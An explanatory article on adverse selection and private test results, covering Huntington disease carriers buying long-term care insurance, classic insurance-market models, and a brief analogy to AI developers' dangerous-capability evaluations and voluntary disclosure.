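# Adverse selection and private test results, from insurance buyers to AI developers

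## What adverse selection is, and why a private test result matters

Adverse selection is the tendency of people who privately know they are high risk to take up a deal priced for the average. Writers on life insurance discussed the problem in the 1860s, and the phrase dates from the 1870s. Economists took it up more generally after 1970, when George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how one side's hidden knowledge can shrink a market. The same problem arises wherever one party knows its own risk and another has to set a price, condition or permission without knowing it. The private knowledge is often only a hunch about one's health or habits, but sometimes it is a test result that the other side cannot see, such as the result of a genetic test or a company's measurement of what its new AI model can do.

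Suppose a healthy 40-year-old American has tested positive for the mutation that causes Huntington disease, and she applies for long-term care insurance, which covers help at home or a place in a nursing home. Huntington disease is an incurable inherited disorder that damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms typically begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients on average need at least ten years of care. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Adverse Selection*, reviewed a number of application forms for such policies. The forms began with a list of diagnosed conditions that would probably disqualify an applicant. Huntington disease was on the list, but a carrier without symptoms does not yet have the disease. The forms had no questions about genetic risk, family history or the cause of a parent's death. Insurers typically did want records from any primary care doctor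 the applicant had seen in the past eighteen months, but she could get round that by never raising the subject with her doctor, or by changing doctors early enough. She would therefore pay the same price as a neighbour with no Huntington disease in the family. Oster and her co-authors say this should not be called fraud, because the insurer never asked. Application forms may have changed since 2009.

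A news item on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American non-profit, describes a milder case of the same kind. Pat Reilly, a 77-year-old retired social worker in Michigan, had a mother with Alzheimer's disease. Her insurer tested Reilly's memory three times before issuing her a long-term care policy. She knew, but the insurer did not, that she carried ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's. The memory tests measured her condition on the day, while the gene test indicated her risk over the years the policy would cover.

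### Types, overseers and terms

A party's *type* is its risk level, which the party knows and the other side cannot see. The *overseer* is the less informed side, which sets the price, condition or permission. In the Huntington case the overseer is the insurer; elsewhere it may be a regulator, an auditor or a government institute.

An overseer who cannot tell the types apart may offer everyone the same terms, which economists call *pooling*. The alternative is *separating*, in which people of different types choose different terms and so reveal their types. Suppose an insurer sells a cheap policy under which the customer pays for the first year of care, and an expensive one that covers care from the first day. *Moral hazard and selection for voluntary deductibles*, a study of health insurance, describes the prediction of textbook models that people who expect to need a lot of care will buy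 the fuller cover. The insurer can then infer from a customer's choice of policy whether they expect to need a lot of care, which it could not learn from the questions on its form.

Separation does not always work. Oster and colleagues point out that it fails in their setting, where they treat a carrier as certain to claim. An insurer that knew her type would not sell her real insurance at a price she would want to pay. She would prefer any contract meant for low-risk customers to one meant for carriers, so she has no reason to choose a contract that would reveal her type.

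The same paper contains a small model that makes the definition of adverse selection exact. A healthy person has an income of Y₁. With probability q she becomes disabled in the next period and has only Y₂ to live on, which is less. She can buy T units of insurance at a price of γ each, and every unit pays one dollar if she becomes disabled. She goes on buying until the last unit costs her as much satisfaction today as it can be expected to bring her later:

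γ · u′(Y₁ − γT) = q · u′(Y₂ + T)

Here u′ is the value to her of one more dollar, which falls as she has more dollars. If q rises and the price stays the same, the right-hand side grows. Another unit of cover is then worth more than it costs, so she buys more until the two sides are equal again. Adverse selection is this relation, dT/dq > 0, among people who pay the same γ.

Oster and her co-authors stress that the result depends on people differing in q and in nothing else that matters to the purchase. They think this assumption is reasonable for long-term care insurance but not for life insurance, because a person who learns that she carries the mutation also learns to expect a shorter working life and an expensive disability. Her higher chance of dying early makes a policy a better buy, but money also becomes more valuable to her while she is alive, so the two changes may have opposite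 effects on her demand for life insurance.

### Who enters, and what they do afterwards

*Moral hazard* is a change in a party's behaviour once it has cover. The review *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance* distinguishes taking more risks before an illness from using more care once ill. In long-term care, the typical worry is about what relatives do. According to *How should we fund end-of-life care in the US?*, insurance encourages families to replace the care they provide with paid care, even when the paid care adds little.

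People with insurance may claim more because higher-risk people are more likely to buy it (adverse selection) or because being insured changes what they do (moral hazard). Both produce the same pattern in an insurer's records. *Effects of private health insurance on medical expenditure and health service utilization* notes that researchers have used both to explain why enrolment in South Korea's private health insurance is associated with higher spending.

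In an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 buy long-term care insurance. Over some years, 60 of the buyers (30 per cent) enter a nursing home, as do 80 of the 800 people who did not buy (10 per cent). The difficulty is that two quite different histories could explain this gap.

Under pure selection, the buyers already had a 30 per cent chance of entering a care home before they saw a policy. They knew this and bought insurance because of it, and the policy did not change how they lived. Under pure moral hazard, all 1,000 townspeople had the same 10 per cent chance. Some bought insurance for reasons unrelated to their health, and their families then used the cover instead of looking after them at home.

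| | Selection only | Moral hazard only |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to a home among the 200 buyers | 60 | 60 |
| Entries among the 800 others | 80 | 80 |
| Entries among 200 people who get a policy by lottery | 28 | 60 |
| Entries if everyone has a policy | 140 | 300 |

The insurer's records stop at the second row. Assigning policies by lottery would separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because what people know about their risk would no longer affect whether they have cover. A random group of 200 people would have the town's average risk of 14 per cent, unless the policy itself changed their behaviour. Insurers seldom hand out policies this way, so economists look for something close to a lottery or estimate the two effects with a statistical model. Real data also mix the two effects. In the study of voluntary deductibles, which used a statistical model, moral hazard affected the decision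 to see a doctor at all differently from the number of visits that followed.

Adverse selection and moral hazard need different remedies. Asking about genetic tests on the application form would reduce adverse selection but do nothing about moral hazard. Making customers pay part of each bill affects how they behave after buying the policy, though it may also change who wants to buy it. Compulsory cover for everyone ends selection into the scheme, but in the town with moral hazard it would more than double the number of people in nursing homes.

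Genetic tests give researchers an unusually clear way to separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because insurance cannot change whether a person inherited the Huntington mutation. If carriers who know their status hold more insurance than people without the mutation, moral hazard cannot be the reason. Oster and her co-authors found that carriers were up to five times as likely as the general population to own insurance.

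### How a test result differs from a hunch

Even without a test, someone whose father died young, or who drives too fast, knows something about their risk that the insurer may not. A test result can be more precise. The child of a parent with Huntington disease starts with a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation, and the test changes that to 0 or 100 per cent. Other tests are less conclusive. Reilly's ApoE4 result, for example, raised her odds but left the outcome uncertain.

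Wishful thinking can also easily distort a hunch. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, report that untested people at risk of Huntington disease are optimistic about their chances and make decisions about children, savings and work as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed case behave quite differently. Someone who underestimates her own risk has less reason to seek insurance, so a vague private worry may lead to weaker adverse selection than the true odds would suggest.

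The date of a test result also matters. Before it, the applicant knew her risk only from her family history. After it, she knows her type and the insurer cannot detect it until symptoms appear, so she has to buy cover before then. According to Oster and colleagues, a broker might notice the signs of Huntington disease in a casual meeting or over the telephone, and the insurer would then probably refuse cover. Researchers can also use the date to compare the insurance people owned before and after the test.

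An insurer learns little when an applicant says she is healthy, because anyone can say so. A laboratory report is more informative because it is a *verifiable result*, one that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. The insurer can therefore believe any result it sees, but it has difficulty judging applicants who show none.

Finally, people have to choose to get a test result, whereas they can learn their family history without seeking it. A test for the Huntington mutation has existed since 1993, yet only 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk report having taken it before they had any symptoms. Oster and her co-authors attribute this largely to the lack of a treatment and the fear of being unable to live with bad news.

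### Three decisions

Someone who can take such a test decides whether to take it, whether to show the result, and which terms to accept. The 40-year-old applicant took the test, kept the result to herself and accepted the standard policy. Her brother, who had the same odds at birth, might decline the test and go without insurance. A sister with a negative result might gladly show it if any insurer offered a discount.

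The decisions depend on one another, and people can anticipate the later ones. If insurers could demand every existing result, a cautious person might put off the test until she had bought her policy, or never take it. If a negative result earned a lower premium, more people might take the test. So a rule about which results insurers may request can also change how many results exist.

Much of this is hidden from the insurer. An application without a test result may come from someone who never took a test or from someone who took one and didn't disclose the result. Often the insurer observes only the last decision, the purchase, and has to infer the rest from it.

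### Tests of what an AI model can do

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as cyberattack or weapons development. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Its purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, is to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. Developers run such evaluations on their own models, and so do specialist outside firms and government institutes. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of one model's hacking abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The developer usually sees results first because it has the model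 first. It can test unfinished versions for months, while outsiders have to wait for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and can often question a model but not examine its inner workings. Developers also leave much of what they learn from internal evaluations undisclosed, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

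A developer is thus in roughly the same position as the insurance applicant. It decides which evaluations to run, which results to show and which terms to accept. But its results are less conclusive than a gene test because they depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Unlike an applicant, who can't change her genes, the developer can influence the score.

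*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. Developers can also limit the access of the independent firms they invite in, or dispense with their evaluations altogether, as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) noted. Insurers end up with too many high-risk customers because insurance attracts applicants who have had bad news. Voluntary inspection may have the opposite effect, since a developer with a worrying result has the most to lose by letting inspectors in. Inspectors could therefore see too few high-risk models.

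## How hidden risk changes a market

One Huntington carrier who pays the ordinary price costs a large insurer very little. But if many customers know their own risk, the insurer has to raise its price to cover the claims, which makes the insurance less attractive to low-risk customers. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this process can continue until nobody trades. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) ranked the paper as probably the most important single contribution to its literature, although two journals had rejected it as trivial and a third as wrong.

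### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, and he didn't claim the example was realistic. Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a car that turns out to be defective. After driving it for some months, she has a fair idea. A potential buyer still can't tell, so good used cars and lemons sell at the same price. The owner of a good car finds that price too low and keeps the car, while the owner of a lemon is happy to sell. Akerlof offered this as a reason why cars lose so much value as soon as they leave the showroom.

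When cars come in only two grades, the lemons still sell. The outcome can be worse when quality varies continuously. Suppose that quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2 across all the cars, and that an owner values her car at x while a potential buyer values it at 1.5x. If both sides could see each car's quality, every car would sell, provided the buyers had enough money.

Now suppose that only the owners know x. At a price p, an owner sells if her car is worth no more than p to her. The cars on offer therefore run from worthless ones up to quality p, and their average quality is p/2. To a buyer, the average car on offer is worth

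1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for example, he would be paying 1 for a car worth 0.75 to him on average, so he refuses. Cutting the price to 0.75 doesn't help, because the owners of the best cars then withdraw them and the average car left is worth only 0.56 to him. The same thing happens at every price above zero, and no car sells. The traders forgo a gain that averages half a unit per car. For Akerlof this lost business was the major cost of dishonesty, since it comes on top of whatever cheated buyers lose.

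In insurance the buyer has the hidden knowledge, so the price rises instead of falling, and low-risk buyers leave. Akerlof used this argument to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance at the time. He reasoned that applicants could judge their own health better than an insurer could, so each price increase would leave a sicker group of applicants, and there might be no price at which premiums covered claims.

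Akerlof cited a national survey from 1956, in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31 per cent of those over 65. The survey is consistent with his account of adverse selection but does not prove it. Group insurance was the most common form of medical insurance in the United States, and Akerlof linked it to employment. Retirement could therefore have reduced cover among older people even if insurers had known everyone's health.

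### A market that shrinks but survives

Hidden risk does not always make a market collapse completely. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, describe a simple case in which insurers sell one standard policy and compete only on price. As a numerical example, suppose people's expected costs (the claims an insurer would pay for them in an average year) are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. Each person will pay up to 1.2 times their own expected cost, because they would pay an extra fifth to be rid of the risk. Insurance is then worth more to everyone than it costs to provide, so ideally everyone would have it.

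An insurer that knows only the population average starts by charging 500. A person buys if 1.2 times her cost is at least 500, so her cost must be at least 417. The healthiest 42 per cent stay out. The buyers cost 708 on average, so the insurer loses an average of 208 per policy. The next year it charges 708, and more people leave.

| Round | Price | Lowest expected cost among buyers | Share insured | Average cost of buyers |
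|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 417 | 58.3% | 708 |
| 2 | 708 | 590 | 41.0% | 795 |
| 3 | 795 | 663 | 33.7% | 831 |
| 4 | 831 | 693 | 30.7% | 846 |
| 5 | 846 | 705 | 29.5% | 853 |
| Settled | 857 | 714 | 28.6% | 857 |

The price stops rising when it equals the average cost of the people who still buy at that price. Since those people's costs run from p/1.2 to 1,000, the condition is

p = ½ (p/1.2 + 1,000)

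and the solution is p = 857. The 71 per cent of people without insurance would all have paid more than their own cost, but not as much as 857. Full coverage would have been worth 100 per head, over and above the cost of claims, and the market loses 51 of that.

Economists call a run of rounds like this a *death spiral*. Einav and Finkelstein say that health insurers fairly often base prices on the previous period's average cost. An insurer with more foresight could charge 857 from the start but would end up with the same customers.

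How much the market shrinks depends on how much people's expected costs differ. If they ran only from 450 to 550, the average would again be 500, but even the healthiest person would pay up to 540, so everyone would buy. In the wider example, the market survives because the sickest person costs 1,000 and would pay 1,200, so the insurer can always serve a group at the top of the range. Akerlof's car market has no such group because his worst car is worth nothing to anyone. Einav and Finkelstein note that an insurance market can also collapse completely if the worst risks are certain to claim. Cover against a certain loss is worth only what it pays out, so those customers will pay nothing extra.

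Harvard University moved its employees to a voucher-type system for choosing health plans. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, found significant adverse selection after the change and put the resulting loss at 2 to 4 per cent of earlier health spending. In an earlier version of the paper, Cutler and Reber (1996) estimated that selection made employees' response to the new prices three times as large in the long run as in the short run. Competition between the plans also lowered Harvard's premiums. In 1996 they counted this saving as a benefit and judged the reform worthwhile overall. In 1998 they attributed the saving to lower insurer profits, so the only net effect on society was the loss from selection.

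### Selling a price and a quantity together

Insurers usually choose how much cover to offer as well as what to charge. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a contract as a premium and a payout, and allows each customer only one contract. Without that limit, an insurer could learn nothing from a customer's choice of a small policy, because she could buy five of them. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought the limit was realistic for at least some markets, since many policies are void if the customer has another, or exclude losses that another policy covers.

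Suppose everyone has $100 and may lose $64 of it. A person's satisfaction is the square root of her wealth, so an extra dollar matters more to her when she has $36 than when she has $100. High-risk people have a 0.5 chance of the loss and low-risk people a 0.2 chance. Competition lowers the price of each contract until the insurer just breaks even on it. A dollar of cover therefore costs 50 cents if only high-risk people buy it and 20 cents if only low-risk people do.

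If insurers could see each customer's risk, everyone would buy full cover. A high-risk customer would pay 32 and keep 68 whatever happened, while a low-risk customer would pay 12.8 and keep 87.2. But insurers can't see each customer's risk, so high-risk customers would ask for the cheaper policy too, and insurers would lose money on it.

The low-risk policy therefore has to be one that high-risk people don't want. Economists call this requirement the *incentive constraint*. Say the low-risk policy pays c after a loss and costs 0.2c. A high-risk person who bought it would have 100 − 0.2c half the time and 36 + 0.8c the other half. She will stay with her own policy only if

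½√(100 − 0.2c) + ½√(36 + 0.8c) ≤ √68

The two sides are equal when c is about 9.2. A low-risk person can therefore insure only 9.2 of the 64, for a premium of 1.84, and bears the rest of any loss herself. She would buy more at the same rate, but any larger policy would attract the high-risk customers.

A policy with only partial cover deters high-risk customers because the missing cover matters more to someone who expects to need it half the time. High-risk customers get full cover because nobody else wants their expensive policy, so insurers gain nothing by limiting it.

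We can compare outcomes by the certain amount of wealth a person would find equally good. For a low-risk person, this is 84.6 with no insurance, 85.4 with the small policy and 87.2 with full cover at her own rate. The presence of high-risk customers therefore removes more than two thirds of the benefit she could get from insurance. The high-risk customers gain nothing from this, since they would have 68 even in a market of their own. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that everybody could be better off, and nobody worse off, if high-risk people admitted their risk.

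### Why there may be no equilibrium

Rothschild and Stiglitz count a set of contracts as an equilibrium if none of them loses money and no insurer could add a new one that at least breaks even. The two separate policies do not always meet this definition. Suppose 5 per cent of customers are high-risk. The average chance of a loss is then 0.215, and an insurer can break even by offering everyone full cover for 13.76, which leaves each customer with 86.2. Low-risk people prefer that to their small policy, which was worth 85.4 to them, and high-risk people prefer it to the 68 their own policy leaves them, so both groups move to the pooled contract.

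Like the separating contracts, the pooled contract is unstable in this market, because a rival can offer cover of 60 for 12.50. Low-risk customers switch, giving up 4 of cover to save 1.26 on the premium. High-risk customers stay, because they would need the missing cover half the time. The rival's customers cost it 12 each on average, so it earns 0.50 per policy. The first insurer is left with the high-risk customers, who each pay 13.76 and cost 32 on average.

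A pooled full-cover contract can draw customers away from the separate policies when fewer than about 9.2 per cent of customers are high-risk. A pooled contract with less cover can do so at any share below about 12.8 per cent, because low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones through the pooled price and so prefer to buy less cover. Near that limit, the best pooled contract covers roughly 30 of the 64 lost.

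A market is less stable when it has fewer bad risks, because a few high-risk customers add little to a pooled premium and low-risk people would rather pay the extra than accept less cover. The market is also less stable if the two groups' risks are close together, or if people badly want full cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz admitted that they had no simple intuitive explanation for the missing equilibrium. They suggested that a new insurer relies on the way existing policies sort customers, but overlooks how its own arrival will change the sorting. They also reported that an equilibrium never exists if risks vary continuously instead of falling into two groups.

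The absence of an equilibrium is different from the collapse that Akerlof described, though economists have used the word "unraveling" for both. Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, showed that the two can't happen together. Akerlof's collapse occurs when, for every risk level p below 1,

[p / (1 − p)] × [u′(w − l) / u′(w)] ≤ E / (1 − E)

Here w is wealth, l is the loss, u′ is again the value of one more dollar, and E is the average risk of everyone whose risk is at least p. The left-hand side is the most a person would give up if no loss occurs to have one more dollar if it does. The right-hand side is what an insurer must charge for that dollar if everyone riskier also buys. If the condition holds at every level of risk, nobody will pay to join a pool of riskier people, so no insurer can sell anything.

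Suppose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. E is then (1 + p)/2, and the condition holds for everyone as long as a dollar after the loss is worth no more than twice a dollar without it. With square-root utility, wealth of 100 and a loss of 64, a dollar after the loss is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, times a dollar without it, so no insurance is sold, even though everyone with a risk between 0 and 1 would pay more than her own expected cost. With a loss of 84, the ratio rises to 2.5. Some people would then pay to join a pool, but the pool can't last under competition, and the market has no equilibrium. Hendren proved that one of these two failures occurs whenever risks include a continuous range or some people are certain to have the loss.

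Hendren interprets the second failure as showing that the standard idea of competition, in which each firm takes its rivals' offers as fixed, cannot describe insurers when there are gains from trade. The failure doesn't mean that no insurance would be sold in a real market.

### Policies sold at a loss

Rothschild and Stiglitz found that an insurer's loss-making contract can make up for its loss by making another of its contracts more attractive. They had at first assumed that it made no difference whether an insurer could sell more than one contract, because it would have no reason to keep one that lost money.

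In a market where 10 per cent of customers are high-risk, an insurer could sell high-risk customers full cover for 24, which is 8 below cost, and sell low-risk customers cover of 32.3 for 7.35, which is 0.89 above cost. It has nine low-risk customers for each high-risk one, so the profits pay for the losses. Both groups prefer this pair to the separate policies. Low-risk customers benefit from paying the subsidy because it makes high-risk customers less tempted to buy the low-risk policy, so the insurer can offer more cover in that policy. Subsidised pairs can draw customers away from the separate policies at any high-risk share below about 17.7 per cent.

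By Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition, the pair can't last either, because a rival can copy the profitable policy and leave the other insurer with the losses. The economist Charles Wilson instead assumed that a newcomer must still make a profit after other insurers have withdrawn any policies that lose money because of its arrival. In the earlier example, the rival offered cover of 60 for 12.50. Once the first insurer withdrew its pooled contract, the high-risk customers would follow the low-risk ones to the rival and raise its average cost to 12.90. The rival would then lose 0.40 per policy, so it would not make the offer if it foresaw this.

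Under Wilson's rule, the separate policies remain wherever they were already stable. Elsewhere, the outcome is the pooled contract that low-risk customers like best. Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence developed related models in which pairs of policies can last even when one subsidises the other. Hendren notes that in all these models the market realises the gains from trade.

Rothschild and Stiglitz found it peculiar that, in Wilson's approach, insurers respond to a newcomer by dropping policies but never by adding any. They also couldn't see why a single firm in a competitive market would consider how its offer affects everyone else. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later modelled a market in which insurers and customers choose what to disclose about the policies they have sold or bought. An equilibrium always exists in this model. Everyone buys the pooled contract that low-risk people like best,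 and high-risk people secretly top it up to full cover at their own, higher rate.

The table compares these arrangements in the market where 10 per cent of customers are high-risk. Each figure is the certain wealth that a customer would find as good as the arrangement.

| Arrangement | High-risk customer | Low-risk customer |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Separate policies, each breaking even | 68.0 | 85.4 |
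| Wilson's pooled contract | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Subsidised pair | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| Pooled contract with a secret top-up | 77.9 | 85.7 |
| Full cover for everyone at the average price | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Insurers can see types | 68.0 | 87.2 |

The choice of model affects results far more for high-risk customers than for low-risk ones, whose results differ by only 0.1 across the three pooled or subsidised arrangements. Economists have not agreed on which model is right. Hendren (2015) told students in *Modeling Insurance Markets* that there was still no well-agreed model of competitive insurance markets after 50 years of research.

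### Making everyone buy

All these problems arise because low-risk people can leave the market or switch to a policy that high-risk people don't want. A law that requires everyone to buy the same cover removes both options. Akerlof saw this as a major argument for Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. He wrote that every older person might be willing to pay the expected cost of her own care, yet no private company could afford to sell her a policy.

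In the example with costs from 0 to 1,000, a mandate lowers the price from 857 to 500 and covers everyone. The average gain is 51 per person, the same amount the voluntary market had lost, but it is spread very unevenly. People who were already insured save 357 each. The healthiest 42 per cent have to pay more than the policy is worth to them, by 250 on average. Someone with an expected cost of 100 would have paid up to 120 for insurance and now pays 500.

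The same transfer appears in the two-type example. With 10 per cent high-risk customers, full cover costs 14.72 per person. Each low-risk person pays 1.92 more than her own expected cost, and each high-risk person pays 17.28 less. Low-risk people are still better off than with no insurance, but slightly worse off than with their small separate policy. Once high-risk people make up more than about 13 per cent of the market, low-risk people would rather have no insurance than pay the average price for full cover. The law then has to keep them in the pool against their interests, at least as they see those interests once they know their type.

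Einav and Finkelstein add that a mandate can cover too many people if policies are expensive to run. Suppose each policy costs 100 to sell and administer, and people value being insured at an average of 100 beyond their claims. Universal cover then brings no net gain, while a voluntary market would cover only the riskiest 14 per cent but produce a gain of about 12 per head. Adverse selection alone is therefore not enough to justify a mandate, because its value also depends on measured costs and on what people will pay.

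### What the results depend on

These models assume that people know their own risk, though not necessarily precisely. Rothschild and Stiglitz give the example of drivers who know whether they drink but not how much drinking affects them. The analysis still holds if people's estimates are right on average. It is weaker where people systematically deceive themselves, as many untested people at risk of Huntington disease appear to do. Ignorance is much less damaging when both sides share it. Akerlof showed that his car market works normally when buyers and sellers have the same imperfect estimate of each car's quality.

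Insurers can't observe how risky a customer is. If they can see something related to risk, such as age, and the law lets them use it, the market splits into groups with separate prices. The same reasoning applies to the risk that remains hidden within each group.

The models also require many buyers, so that an insurer can rely on average costs. With six customers, one unexpected claim could affect the insurer's results more than anything it had inferred about their types. Having many buyers doesn't help if all the losses come at once, so Rothschild and Stiglitz exclude risks such as nuclear war, flood and plague.

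Their model depends on the rule of one policy per customer, but Akerlof's does not. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) finds that Einav and Finkelstein's price-only approach gives essentially the same lessons when people can buy as much cover as they like from several insurers at a constant price per unit.

Finally, in the basic models everyone dislikes risk equally, so the people with the highest expected costs always value insurance most. If cautious people are both safer and keener to buy insurance, a price rise may drive out high-risk people first.

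## Whether people act on genetic test results

Akerlof, Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that people who know they are high risk want more cover than other people. This is hard to check because researchers, like insurers, usually can't see what people know about their own risk. Genetic tests make it easier, because a researcher who learns someone's result, or can work it out, can then look at what insurance that person bought.

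Oster and colleagues studied people from families with Huntington disease because they held a great deal of private information and had good reason to use it. Chance alone determines which children of an affected parent inherit the mutation, so carriers and non-carriers from these families should be alike, on average, except for the gene. Carriers who live long enough will develop the disease, and between 70 and 80 per cent of patients enter a nursing home, where they stay for about six years on average. Long-term care insurance is therefore clearly useful to carriers.

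She could also expect to pay the ordinary price, because the application forms did not ask about genetic risk and the later checks were light. Insurers told Oster and her co-authors that they would rarely require a physical examination for anyone under 65, though they usually required a telephone call and a drug screen. Most Americans with this insurance buy it individually or through a small group, so what people know about their own risk affects who is covered more than it would in a large employer's scheme.

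### The at-risk families and the comparison group

The data on at-risk families came from PHAROS, a study that began in 1999 and enrolled 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada. Each participant had a parent or other close relative with Huntington disease, had no symptoms and had not taken the test. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months and, at some visits, asked about their insurance. A doctor also examined their movements and scored them from 0 (normal) to 4 (unmistakable signs of the disease). Oster and her co-authors left out people who scored 4, who would have had trouble buying a policy and might already have been claiming on one.

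About a tenth of the participants took the genetic test outside the study and so knew their results. The PHAROS researchers had tested everyone's DNA, but they did not tell the participants or the examining doctors the results. Oster and her co-authors did not yet have those results either, so they had to infer which of these participants were carriers. They counted a participant as a carrier if a doctor later gave her a score of 3 or 4 or if she put her own chance of having the mutation at 100 per cent, and as a non-carrier if she put it at zero. These rules classified 67 of the 91 cases.

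The general-population data come from the Health and Retirement Survey, which covers Americans over 50 and some younger spouses. The comparison includes only respondents aged 65 or under, but they still averaged 58, while the PHAROS participants averaged about 41. Because older people are more likely to own long-term care insurance, this age difference should make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

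### What a policy was worth, and who had one

A policy's attractiveness can be measured by its load, which is the expected payout minus the premium, divided by the premium. Oster and her co-authors took their method from Brown and Finkelstein's *Why is the market for long-term care insurance so small?* (2007), which found that typical premiums were well above expected benefits. They adapted the method to people at risk of Huntington disease by assuming that such people were more likely to need care, never recovered enough to do without it, and died sooner once they were receiving it.

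An ordinary buyer faces a load of −0.18, so she can expect to get back 82 cents for each dollar she pays in. At age 40, someone with a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation faces a load of +1.40 and can expect $2.40 back. A known carrier faces a load of +2.96 and can expect almost $4 back. The middle figure is close to halfway between the other two, as expected for someone equally likely to belong to either group.

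| Group | Load | Share with long-term care insurance | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | −0.18 | 9.9% | 5,980 people |
| At risk, untested | +1.40 | 24.8% | 2,436 visits |
| Tested, carriers | +2.96 | 49.2% | 71 visits |
| Tested, non-carriers | about −0.18 | 18.8% | 32 visits |

Ownership rises with the load, and differences in age or income do not explain the pattern. When Oster and her co-authors weighted the general survey to match the ages in PHAROS, ownership in the general population fell to 8.2 per cent. After they controlled for age, income, education, family and employment, at-risk people were still 14 percentage points more likely to have a policy. In a comparison with a household spending survey that matched better on age, the gap was 18 points, or about 14 if households mentioned only half of their policies.

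Only part of the fivefold gap between carriers and the general population might be due to a test result. The rise from 10 to 25 per cent occurs among untested people who know only their family history, which leaves the further rise to 49 per cent as the possible effect of testing.

The tested non-carriers make the first of these steps harder to interpret. Their risk is the same as anyone else's, yet 19 per cent of them had a policy, about twice the share in the general population. Some may have bought it before the test and kept it. Oster and her co-authors think it more likely that cautious, well-prepared people are keener both to take a test and to buy insurance. People who have watched a parent need years of care may also value a policy more, whatever their own risk.

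Comparing carriers with non-carriers who also took the test is therefore the best way to isolate the effect of the result, because both groups have the family history and chose to be tested. Carriers were 2.6 times as likely as these non-carriers to own a policy, a ratio smaller than five but still large.

### How firm the result is

This is also the comparison with the fewest people. The 71 and 32 observations are visits, and they come from at most 67 people, many of whom must appear more than once. A simple test of 49 against 19 per cent gives a p-value of 0.003, about what one gets by treating every visit as a separate person. The main analysis by Oster and her co-authors adjusts for repeated visits and for differences such as age and income. It finds a gap of 31 points with a p-value of 0.06, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large about 6 times in 100 if the test result had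 no bearing on ownership. The true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to more than 60 points.

The timing of purchases gives some further evidence that people act on their results. Two visits before they first reported a test, people who were later tested were no more likely to have insurance than people who were never tested. At visits after that first report, carriers were 47 percentage points more likely to have insurance than untested at-risk people, while non-carriers were 4 points less likely. If tested people owned more insurance only because they were more cautious, ownership should have been higher before the test, and in both groups after it. The 47-point estimate is again very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 12 to 82 points.

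Some people may also have bought a policy just before the test, perhaps as a precaution. Ownership was 17 points higher at the last visit before they reported the test, but the margin of error is so wide that there may have been no increase. If the increase was real, part of the adverse selection happened before anyone had a result, and comparing ownership before and after the test would miss that part.

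Errors in the inferred test results could also matter. Oster and her co-authors were more confident about who was a carrier than about who was not, and they thought that most of the 24 people they couldn't classify had probably tested negative. Their rules easily identified carriers who developed signs of the disease during the study, but might have left carriers with many healthy years ahead unclassified. The carriers they identified may therefore have been closer than average to needing care, and more eager to insure.

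Oster and her co-authors checked whether people who chose to be tested already differed from other at-risk people. Before the test, those who later took it were 3 percentage points more likely to own insurance. This small gap suggests the groups were similar, but with so few tested people the true difference could have been nearly 20 points. PHAROS also excluded anyone who had been tested before it began, so it contains relatively few of the people who are keenest to know. Their absence can't have changed the figure for untested people by much, because so few at-risk people ever take the test.

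There is therefore strong evidence that at-risk families buy more insurance. The evidence that a test result further increases buying is good but rests on a few dozen people. These detailed figures come from the 2009 working paper, which also used them to forecast the insurance market's future. Oster and colleagues published a version in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2010, and its abstract repeats the "up to 5 times" figure and cites the same two comparisons to support it.

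### Why many carriers had no policy

The standard policy cost about $1,190 a year and offered carriers a return of almost $4 on the dollar. Yet Oster and her co-authors estimated that only 50 to 75 per cent of known carriers had one, depending on the analysis, and asked why the share wasn't closer to 100 per cent.

They suggest that some carriers were counting on Medicaid, the American public programme that pays for care for people with little money. They describe the PHAROS participants as relatively poor, but that doesn't fit very well with the rest of their data. Participants averaged 15 years of education, two more than people in the general survey, and 87 per cent had jobs. Counting on Medicaid may still have been reasonable, since a long illness can use up most people's savings. Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, in *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance*, note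 that Medicaid pays for about half of all nursing home care in the United States.

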